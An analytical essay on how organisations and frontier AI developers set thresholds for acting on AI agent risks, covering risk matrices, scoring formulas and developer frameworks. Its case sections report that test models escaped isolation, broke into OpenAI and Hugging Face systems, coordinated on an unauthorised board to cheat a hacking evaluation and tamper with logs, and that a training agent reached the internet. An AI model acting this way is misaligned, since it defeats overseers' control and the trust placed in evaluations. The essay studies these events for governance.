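| Impact 1 | none | none | none | none | none |

The conservative stance flags everything that the other two flag, as it should. The problem is that the aggressive stance flags (5, 1) and (5, 2), at the top left, and the moderate stance does not. Suppose a software company with a moderate stance has an agent that could expose every customer's records, and the team scores this risk (5, 2). The company need not act on it. If the company then decides that it can take more risk and adopts the aggressive stance, the exposure becomes relevant and the company has to act on it.

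Adding an override for impact 5 to the moderate stance makes the three rules nest, meaning that each stricter rule flags every pair that a looser one flags. The moderate rule then flags 11 pairs instead of 9, while the aggressive rule flags 8 and the third flags 13. Removing the override from the aggressive stance would also make the rules nest, with 6, 9 and 13 pairs flagged. But this seems worse, because two of the three rules would then fail to flag unlikely catastrophes.

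Risk appetite can include the type of risk as well as the amount. A startup might accept any number of moderate incidents on its internal systems but not a single one that would destroy it, while a larger company might care more about repeated moderate failures that customers see. Neither company's rule would have to flag every risk that the other's flags. GovTech Singapore could defend its rules this way, but it presents the stances as three levels of one appetite, and its rationale for the moderate one (balancing speed of innovation against customer trust and compliance) gives no reason to ignore catastrophes.

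The rules for the bank and the startup are nested, meaning that one flags everything the other does, but the bank's rule conflicts with the conservative stance, which is also meant for finance. The bank's rule flags (3, 2), which the conservative stance drops, and drops (4, 1) and (5, 1), which the conservative stance flags. A cautious bank consulting the guide would therefore find conflicting advice on whether a catastrophic but very unlikely failure matters. The labels are also used inconsistently. GovTech Singapore's guide calls a rule of at least 3 on both scales moderate, while Khoo and colleagues attribute the same rule, used for Vibe Coder, to "a more conservative stance" because they are comparing it with the research agent's stricter likelihood requirement.

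Two product rules always nest, because raising the cut-off can only remove pairs. Two minimum rules nest as long as neither minimum is lower in the rule for the higher appetite. When rules fail to nest, an override is usually the cause, and a governance team can check for this in a few minutes by marking each rule on the grid.

### The case against risk matrices

All these grid rules are versions of the risk matrix, a table that turns ratings of impact and likelihood into a priority, often coloured green, yellow or red. The best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, and a higher rating to the smaller of two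 risks.

Krisper repeats an example of the last error from Cox and colleagues. A fuel system has two faults. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The first fault is a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible damage, while the second is a high risk because ten pounds counts as marginal or even critical damage. But an ounce five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, so the fault with the lower priority spills over five times as much fuel.

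Agents can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose a customer-service agent issues 40 mistaken refunds of $60 every day. These mistakes cost $876,000 a year, but each one scores (2, 5), and all three of GovTech Singapore's stances drop that score. A one-off mistake that costs $15,000 and may happen this year scores (3, 3), and two of the three stances flag it. Scoring the yearly loss instead of the single mistake would solve this if everyone did it.

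Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why better scoring can't remove all such errors. Cox starts from a modest requirement called weak consistency, which says that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category, where size means probability multiplied by impact. This implies that no cell in the top category can share an edge with a cell in the bottom one, so a matrix needs at least three categories. A relevance criterion has only two, act and don't act, so cells from each must share an edge, and the rule can't be weakly consistent unless it flags everything or nothing.

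The moderate stance can drop a risk with a much larger expected loss than one it flags. Suppose an organisation sets the start of likelihood level 3 at a 10% chance per year. A risk with an 11% chance of costing $11,000 scores (3, 3), and the rule flags it. A risk with a 9% chance of costing $99,000 scores (3, 2), and the rule drops it, even though its expected loss is $8,910, compared with $1,210 for the first. Within one impact level, the dropped risk's expected loss can't be much more than ten times the flagged one's, because the level spans a tenfold range. But level 5 has no upper limit, so a 9% chance of losing $500 million would score (5, 2), and the rule would drop that too. I think this is a much stronger argument for an override than the tidiness of nested rules.

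Weak consistency also rules out flagging any risk in the lowest likelihood category, however severe, because that category includes probabilities close to zero. The overrides in the conservative and aggressive stances break this rule when they flag (5, 1), so expected loss can't justify them. They can still be justified, but only on the grounds that expected value understates losses from which the organisation or the people harmed would not recover, or that nobody should trust a likelihood score of 1 when so much depends on it.

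Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" when severe risks tend to be rare and frequent ones mild. Suppose a matrix splits probability at 50% and loss at $50,000, and is used to rank three risks: a 70% chance of losing $5,000, a 35% chance of losing $40,000 and a 5% chance of losing $70,000. The matrix rates the 35% risk lowest because it is low on both scales, while each of the others is high on one. But the 35% risk has an expected loss of $14,000, compared with $3,500 for each of the others. Picking risks at random would do better in such a case. Eight to Late describes this pattern as quite common, and it is plausible for agents because developers tend to notice and fix failures that are both frequent and severe.

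JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises further objections from a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommend and demonstrate risk matrices. Most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also showed that small changes to the category boundaries can change the order in which risks rank. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

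They also found that the order can depend on which end of the scale gets the high numbers. Five of the 30 papers gave the worst outcomes the lowest scores. On the ARC grid, (3, 3) ranks above the catastrophic risk, (5, 1), because its product is 9 rather than 5. If 1 meant the worst and 5 the mildest, the same risks would be scored (3, 3) and (1, 5). The products would still be 9 and 5, but the lower product would now rank first, so the catastrophic risk would move ahead although neither risk had changed. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold gave a drilling example in which "severe losses" took priority over preventing a blowout until someone reversed the scale.

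Defenders of matrices mostly accept the critics' mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices give some consistency, direct decision-makers to the highest priorities, and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot concedes that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. Primatech, a process-safety firm, takes the middle position that a careful designer who knows what model of risk lies behind the matrix can avoid ranking reversals. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who works on crewed spaceflight, describes a programme that defines the five levels on each scale in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, after which a risk board reviews the evidence.

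Krisper wants organisations to replace matrices with estimated ranges of probability and loss. But for many agent failures, teams don't have good enough data to do this with confidence, and the criticism of matrices doesn't show that rough numerical guesses would lead to better decisions. A relevance criterion doesn't have to rank the risks that pass, so Cox's finding about random pairs matters less than it would for a priority list. Errors at the boundary matter more, because a dropped risk gets no further attention. A sensible compromise would be to use the matrix for most risks and make rough numerical estimates for those just below the boundary and those with an impact of 5.

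### The TrustX framework: one high score decides

Some frameworks score the whole agent instead of each risk, and use the result to decide how much control it needs. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, present one from the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit organisation. (It shares an abbreviation with GovTech Singapore's framework but is unrelated to it.) The assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

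| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Enterprise-wide decisions |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous autonomous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
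| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | No aggregation | Harm from combining data across sessions or by inference |
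| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths |

None of these dimensions directly measures how likely a failure is. The assessor also rates the agent's autonomy on a separate scale from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch.

An agent goes into the high tier if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. It goes into the medium tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and into the low tier if every dimension scores 1. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 can also move a borderline agent from low to medium. A multi-agent system takes the highest tier among its agents. Controls for the low tier include documentation and audit logs. The high tier adds measures such as third-party validation and regulatory reporting, and may require board approval before deployment.

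Liu and colleagues keep the average because they think it helps separate the medium tier from the low one, but an organisation could drop it without changing any agent's tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in the medium or high tier.

The rule is strict. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 combinations, of which one is low, 4,095 are medium and the other 99.2% are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly across these combinations, so this overstates how strict the rule is in practice. But the more dimensions a framework has, the more chances an agent has to score high on at least one. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, the rule would rate 19% of agents as high with two dimensions and 72% with twelve.

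Liu and colleagues apply the framework to seven typical agents and rate four high, three medium and none low. The high-tier agents are autonomous agents, physical agents such as self-driving cars, agents that call outside tools, and decision-support systems. Decision-support systems average only 1.42 and are rated high solely because of data sensitivity. The medium-tier agents are knowledge assistants, transaction agents and a coding assistant that only suggests completions. A separate table in the paper lists low as the expected tier for this kind of coding assistant, but it is rated medium because it keeps some memory within a session and can access confidential code. Both would be true of most office software with an AI assistant.

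The transaction agent is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues define this type as able to execute financial or commercial actions, and the rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet the example scores 1 for action authority, which means read-only or advisory, and 1 for reversibility, which implies that every payment can be undone. With a 3 for action authority, the agent would be in the high tier, and the tally would be five high and two medium. The scores are illustrative, but this one matters because when a single dimension can set the tier, one wrong score can put an agent in the wrong tier.

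Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may discourage useful but risky tools, such as ambient voice technology, which has improved clinical efficiency in Britain's National Health Service despite its high-risk features. They defend the framework's strictness mainly by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They also argue that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards, that strictness leads to better innovation in the long run, and that tools which ignore governance won't survive once the law becomes binding.

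The point about offsetting is a good one, because having no memory doesn't make an agent that can make irreversible payments any safer. But this only shows that a high score should not be hidden by an average, and an organisation could avoid that by requiring strong controls for the dimension that scored high. A decision-support tool that reads medical records needs strict data controls, but not obviously every control that an autonomous agent with four high scores needs. Liu and colleagues offer no evidence for their predictions about innovation. If most of an organisation's agents end up in the high tier, it will still need another way to decide which to deal with first.

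### Other formulas for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) also scores whole systems, but it multiplies the scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the enterprise depends on the system, permission is what the system can read, write or execute, and impact is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly cause. The method starts from the worst case and leaves out the likelihood of failure, on the grounds that threats change while the potential consequences stay much the same. The result places a system in a low, medium or high tier, which determines how many of the Alliance's roughly 240 controls apply.

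The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) points out that multiplying scores is practical because a small improvement in one factor noticeably lowers the total. Reducing an agent's permissions from 3 to 2, for example, cuts its score by a third. But Liu and colleagues reject letting a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. Under multiplication, a system that scores 3 for criticality and impact but 1 for autonomy and permission gets 9, while one that scores 2 on everything gets 16. If a single 3 were enough to decide the rating, the first system would rank higher.

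*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* gives an example with the same structure. Two hypothetical biological agents are scored out of 6 on three properties, one (3, 3, 6) and the other (4, 4, 4). The first has the higher single score, but the second has the higher product, 64 against 54. Neither ranking is wrong in itself. When an organisation chooses a formula, it decides whether one extreme property worries it more than several fairly bad ones, often without anyone discussing it. The Cloud Security Alliance sensibly advises keeping the separate scores alongside the total, since two systems with the same total can be risky in very different ways.

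The Alliance gives the wrong total for its example of a high-risk agent, which can change access policies in a live system. The agent's scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 multiply to 54, but the Alliance prints 48, which no four scores from 1 to 3 can produce. The text also describes five-point scales, while the scoring table uses three points, so the 48 may be left over from an earlier version. An organisation that adopts the formula should settle the scale before it sets any cut-off, because four five-point scores can reach 625 and four three-point scores only 81.

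OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, scores individual vulnerabilities in agents. Its system, AIVSS, reached version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the ordinary CVSS severity of a software flaw, from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent's features:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

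AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers are known to exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. The idea is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on it. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but F is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score is 7.1.

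This formula compresses the scores. Before the uplift, OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical flaws, three high, three medium and one low. Afterward, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. For a very capable agent, the original flaw has little effect on the score. With F at 9.5 and a working demonstration of the attack, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2 ends up at 9.4, which is critical. OWASP reasonably treats a large uplift as a reason to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. But a rule that requires action on every high or critical score would apply to all ten examples.

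OWASP warns users that the scores are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them are not, and tells users not to average scores or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. But Krisper's objection to arithmetic on such scales applies to the formula itself, which adds and multiplies scores to reach the final number.

The mitigation factor (M) creates a different problem by keeping every strongly mitigated vulnerability out of the high band. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so the score cannot exceed 6.7, and the high band starts at 7.0. An organisation that acts only on high and critical scores would therefore ignore any vulnerability whose mitigation was judged strong, however severe the flaw and however capable the agent. OWASP reduces this problem by assuming no mitigation unless the assessor can show that it works. It would be safer still to leave M at 1 when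 deciding which vulnerabilities are relevant, and to use the mitigated score only when judging residual risk.

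## How frontier AI developers decide which risks to act on

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly choose a few kinds of severe harm in advance, rather than scoring long lists of risks on two scales. For each harm, they decide what a model would have to be able to do before the harm became a serious possibility, and they have to act when a model reaches that level. They test for capabilities because nobody can calculate a failure rate for events that have never happened, such as a novice building a biological weapon with an AI model's help. A company can still measure how much help a model gives with such a task.

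The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a general method in which a developer sets risk thresholds beforehand, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and prepares to pause if those mitigations aren't in place. METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced models, lists similar commitments from developers' own policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including conditions for halting development.

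### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives explicit tests for choosing the harms. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but the April 2025 version is the one it was applying that summer. OpenAI treats an AI capability as a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
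- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

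A capability must meet all five criteria, so this works like a minimum rule with five scales instead of two. The plausibility criterion requires a possible route to the harm but sets no minimum probability, and none of the other four is a likelihood score either. The severity threshold is far higher than in an ordinary company's risk register. GovTech Singapore's top impact level starts at a loss of $1 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the damage OpenAI's threshold requires. OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms by other means, and that the high threshold ensures the worst risks get enough attention.

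The measurability test is the most questionable of the five because it depends on the state of testing rather than the danger. OpenAI puts capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm into "Research Categories" for further study. These include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), deliberately underperforming in safety tests, and undermining safeguards. They also include nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. A risk can therefore get less formal treatment because it is hard to measure, even though that difficulty might be a reason for more caution.

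Three categories pass, and each has two capability levels. In shortened form, they are:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
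| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls in all three categories. It also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with High biological or cyber capability. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

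*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Both gaps became important in 2026.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework separates inherent from residual risk fairly well. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and that rating took safeguards into account. Now OpenAI first measures capability using a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound. A separate report then assesses the safeguards and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to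 the company's leaders, who decide. The group uses both test results and its own judgement to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Other developers and the EU draw the list differently

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have access to much the same research but reached opposite decisions about closely related risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and seemed to need society-level solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which uses "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations.

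Anthropic's list differs again. Its August 2026 Risk Report examines misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. It treats misalignment as a threat in its own right and has no separate heading for cyberattack. The emphasis on misalignment is fairly recent. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) stated that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly to address misuse by people. That report, on misalignment, was practice for obligations that the policy might impose later.

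Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 for EU and Californian law, so it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, although neither is a Tracked Category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

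The Code's acceptance criteria let companies set their own thresholds. For each of the four risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may also use the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain why its tiers, with a safety margin, make each risk and the overall risk acceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

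These criteria cover more than a relevance criterion does, because they also determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The requirement to judge overall risk is an advantage over rules that examine risks one at a time. But two companies can follow the Code faithfully and still accept quite different amounts of risk.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act, such as being able to give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. A risk threshold is an amount of risk that the developer will not exceed, such as a 1% chance per year of a stated harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to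 help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a company will accept at most one additional successful attack of some kind per hundred years because of its model. About 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. The model may then raise each group's chance to 0.15% at most, because

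20 × (0.0015 − 0.001) = 0.01 extra attacks a year.

The capability threshold is therefore an increase of 0.05 percentage points in a group's chance of success. Nobody could test this directly, because even showing that the chance is below 0.15% would take 2,000 realistic attempts without a success, by the 3/n rule for events that never occur in n trials. Companies instead use descriptions like "meaningful help to novices", which experts can assess with much smaller trials. But these descriptions don't account for the number of groups. If that number doubles, the permissible increase halves, even though the model is the same.

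The case for risk thresholds is that they account for everything that affects the outcome, including how many people use the model, how many of them are malicious and how good society's defences are. They can also be compared with the limits that regulators set for other hazards, and a board can debate them without understanding the tests. A capability threshold also contains a judgement about acceptable risk, but leaves it unstated. For example, OpenAI decided that strong safeguards should begin when a model can help novices, without having to say how many attacks a year would be tolerable.

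The main argument against basing decisions on risk estimates is that the estimates can be far off. Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities, each known only to within a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way, so an estimate of 1% a year would be compatible with a true risk anywhere from under 0.1% to nearly 12%. A company under commercial pressure could choose defensible inputs that put the estimate on whichever side of a threshold in that range suited it. It has less freedom with a test result, though it can still choose which tests to run.

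Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's compromise seems right within its limits, but it requires companies to publish the risk thresholds behind their capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines the harm in numbers but gives no acceptable probability for it. Instead, it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, since OpenAI's own safeguards would then prevent less harm. It must first conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions help, but a rule based on the additional risk from one company's model can still permit a total level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

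### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

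METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

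This danger was well known before July, and OpenAI's written criteria had partly anticipated it. The framework's entry for High cyber capability warns that an autonomous model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The framework also listed "Undermining safeguards" as a Research Category. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presented a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside four developers, including OpenAI.

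The rules that required action fit the situation much less well. High cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test of a research model is not obviously a deployment. Safeguards during development become mandatory only at Critical. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI's framework allows it to apply the rules to a model during development, but only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

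The way the framework measures capability also added to the exposure. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI has to test it with its refusals mostly removed, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the model may then be at its most dangerous during the test that decides which safeguards it needs. A developer should therefore choose the safeguards for a test based on the highest capability the model might plausibly have, not its last confirmed rating.

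A second selection rule failed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run that used tools. This rule was effectively a relevance criterion, and it excluded the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the underestimate.

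In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The new capability threshold was much lower, but it still depended on rating models correctly, which had gone wrong before. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring everything its frontier models did in research and internal use. This takes a lot of computing power, but OpenAI no longer has to guess which frontier models are dangerous enough to monitor.

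The harm in July fell far short of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so an organisation that looked only for severe harm could have dismissed it. An ordinary company using GovTech Singapore's anchors would probably have scored a break-in at another firm 4 or 5 for impact, because of possible criminal liability and reputational damage. Developers with very high severity bars seem to need a separate rule for smaller incidents that follow the same route as a catastrophe. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations.

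### Astra reaches the Critical level

A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached its highest threshold, Critical cyber capability. Without waiting for proof, it paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

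In this case, the written criteria covered the risk and led to burdensome action. The standard of proof also helped, because developers act earlier if they only need to be unable to rule out a risk than if they must first show it exists. The lower standard makes sense when a late response could be much worse than an unnecessary pause.

The criteria lacked an agreed response to a model reaching Critical. In 2025 OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any model did so, and that it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August it still described the update as future work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

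This is arguably consistent with the framework, since OpenAI specified new safeguards and allowed work to resume only where they were in place. But it wrote the requirements for the Critical level while it had a model at that level waiting for release. This is the same problem as setting a relevance threshold after seeing the scores, with far more money at stake.

### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

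Anthropic's August Risk Report comes closer to using a risk threshold, though in words instead of numbers. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" for its models as of mid-July, up from "very low" in the previous report, in February. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. The risk was already on Anthropic's written list, and the harder problem was deciding how large it was. If the same evidence fits two neighbouring ratings and a rule requires action at only one of them, whether the developer has to act will depend heavily on who does the rating.

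METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

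METR had made a similar criticism of the February edition earlier in the year. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because a "low" risk rating based on effective safeguards may still hold for a somewhat better model, while one based on the model being incapable of causing a catastrophe may not hold for the next release. In effect, METR accepted a claim about risk because it accepted a claim about capability. This supports the view that capability is the part of the problem people can currently assess best, but it also means that someone should state how much more capable a model could become before the "low" rating no longer applies.

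### Safety cases reverse the burden of proof

After July, OpenAI began to move towards a different kind of criterion, based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

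OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, applies this thinking throughout a model's life, from research to internal deployment to external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Research models haven't finished their safety training, sometimes work in very large groups (OpenAI's example has 10,000 agents), and take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

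A capability threshold triggers extra safeguards when there is evidence that a model may be dangerous, whereas a safety case requires evidence that the model is safe enough for work to continue. The July model would have needed a safety case because it was a frontier model in research, regardless of its estimated hacking ability. Safety cases can still depend on capability estimates, because a developer can base one on the claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm. METR accepted Anthropic's rating largely on that basis. If the developer has underestimated the model, such a safety case fails in the same way as a capability threshold.

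A smaller incident followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new written criteria clearly covered this. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the work should have stopped about two hours earlier.

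OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though the system doesn't shorten the time people take to give that order.

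## Turning a stated risk appetite into thresholds

OpenAI started by defining a catastrophe, which an ordinary organisation rarely does. It is more likely to start with a general statement of risk appetite that its board approved before it used any AI agents. Its governance team then has to turn that statement into scores.

British government guidance grades risk appetite on five levels: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. An averse department avoids a risk wherever it can, while an eager one will choose an option with a high potential reward even if the risk is high. Departments pick a level for each category of risk, so one department may be averse to security risks but open to risks from new technology. An agent that reads confidential case files poses both kinds of risk.

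Banks are usually more exact. The Financial Stability Board expects a bank's appetite statement to combine words with figures, set relative to measures such as earnings and capital. A bank might state that it will accept operational losses of up to 1% of its income in a year.

Guidance on AI has so far concentrated on who should set the appetite. *Purpose of the Toolkit*, from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), gives this job to senior leaders and has an "AI governance officer" oversee the policies that follow. MindForge, a consortium of financial firms, advises its industry to build AI risks into an enterprise's existing risk appetite, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. AI Forum New Zealand's *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite* recommends rechecking that the use of AI matches the appetite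 whenever either changes. It also refers readers to ISACA's advice on adapting appetite statements to AI, which includes examples for chatbots.

A stated risk appetite may not give a team a threshold. Suppose a board has declared a "low appetite for operational risk", meaning the risk of loss from outside events or from failed processes, people or systems. That covers almost anything an agent can do wrong. One manager takes the phrase to allow each agent a 10% chance a year of losing more than $100,000. Another takes it to allow a 10% chance a year that at least one of the company's agents loses that much. If the company runs 20 agents that fail independently, the second reading allows each agent a chance of only about 0.5%. Both readings fit the statement, because it gives no amount, probability or period and doesn't specify whether it covers one agent or all of them.

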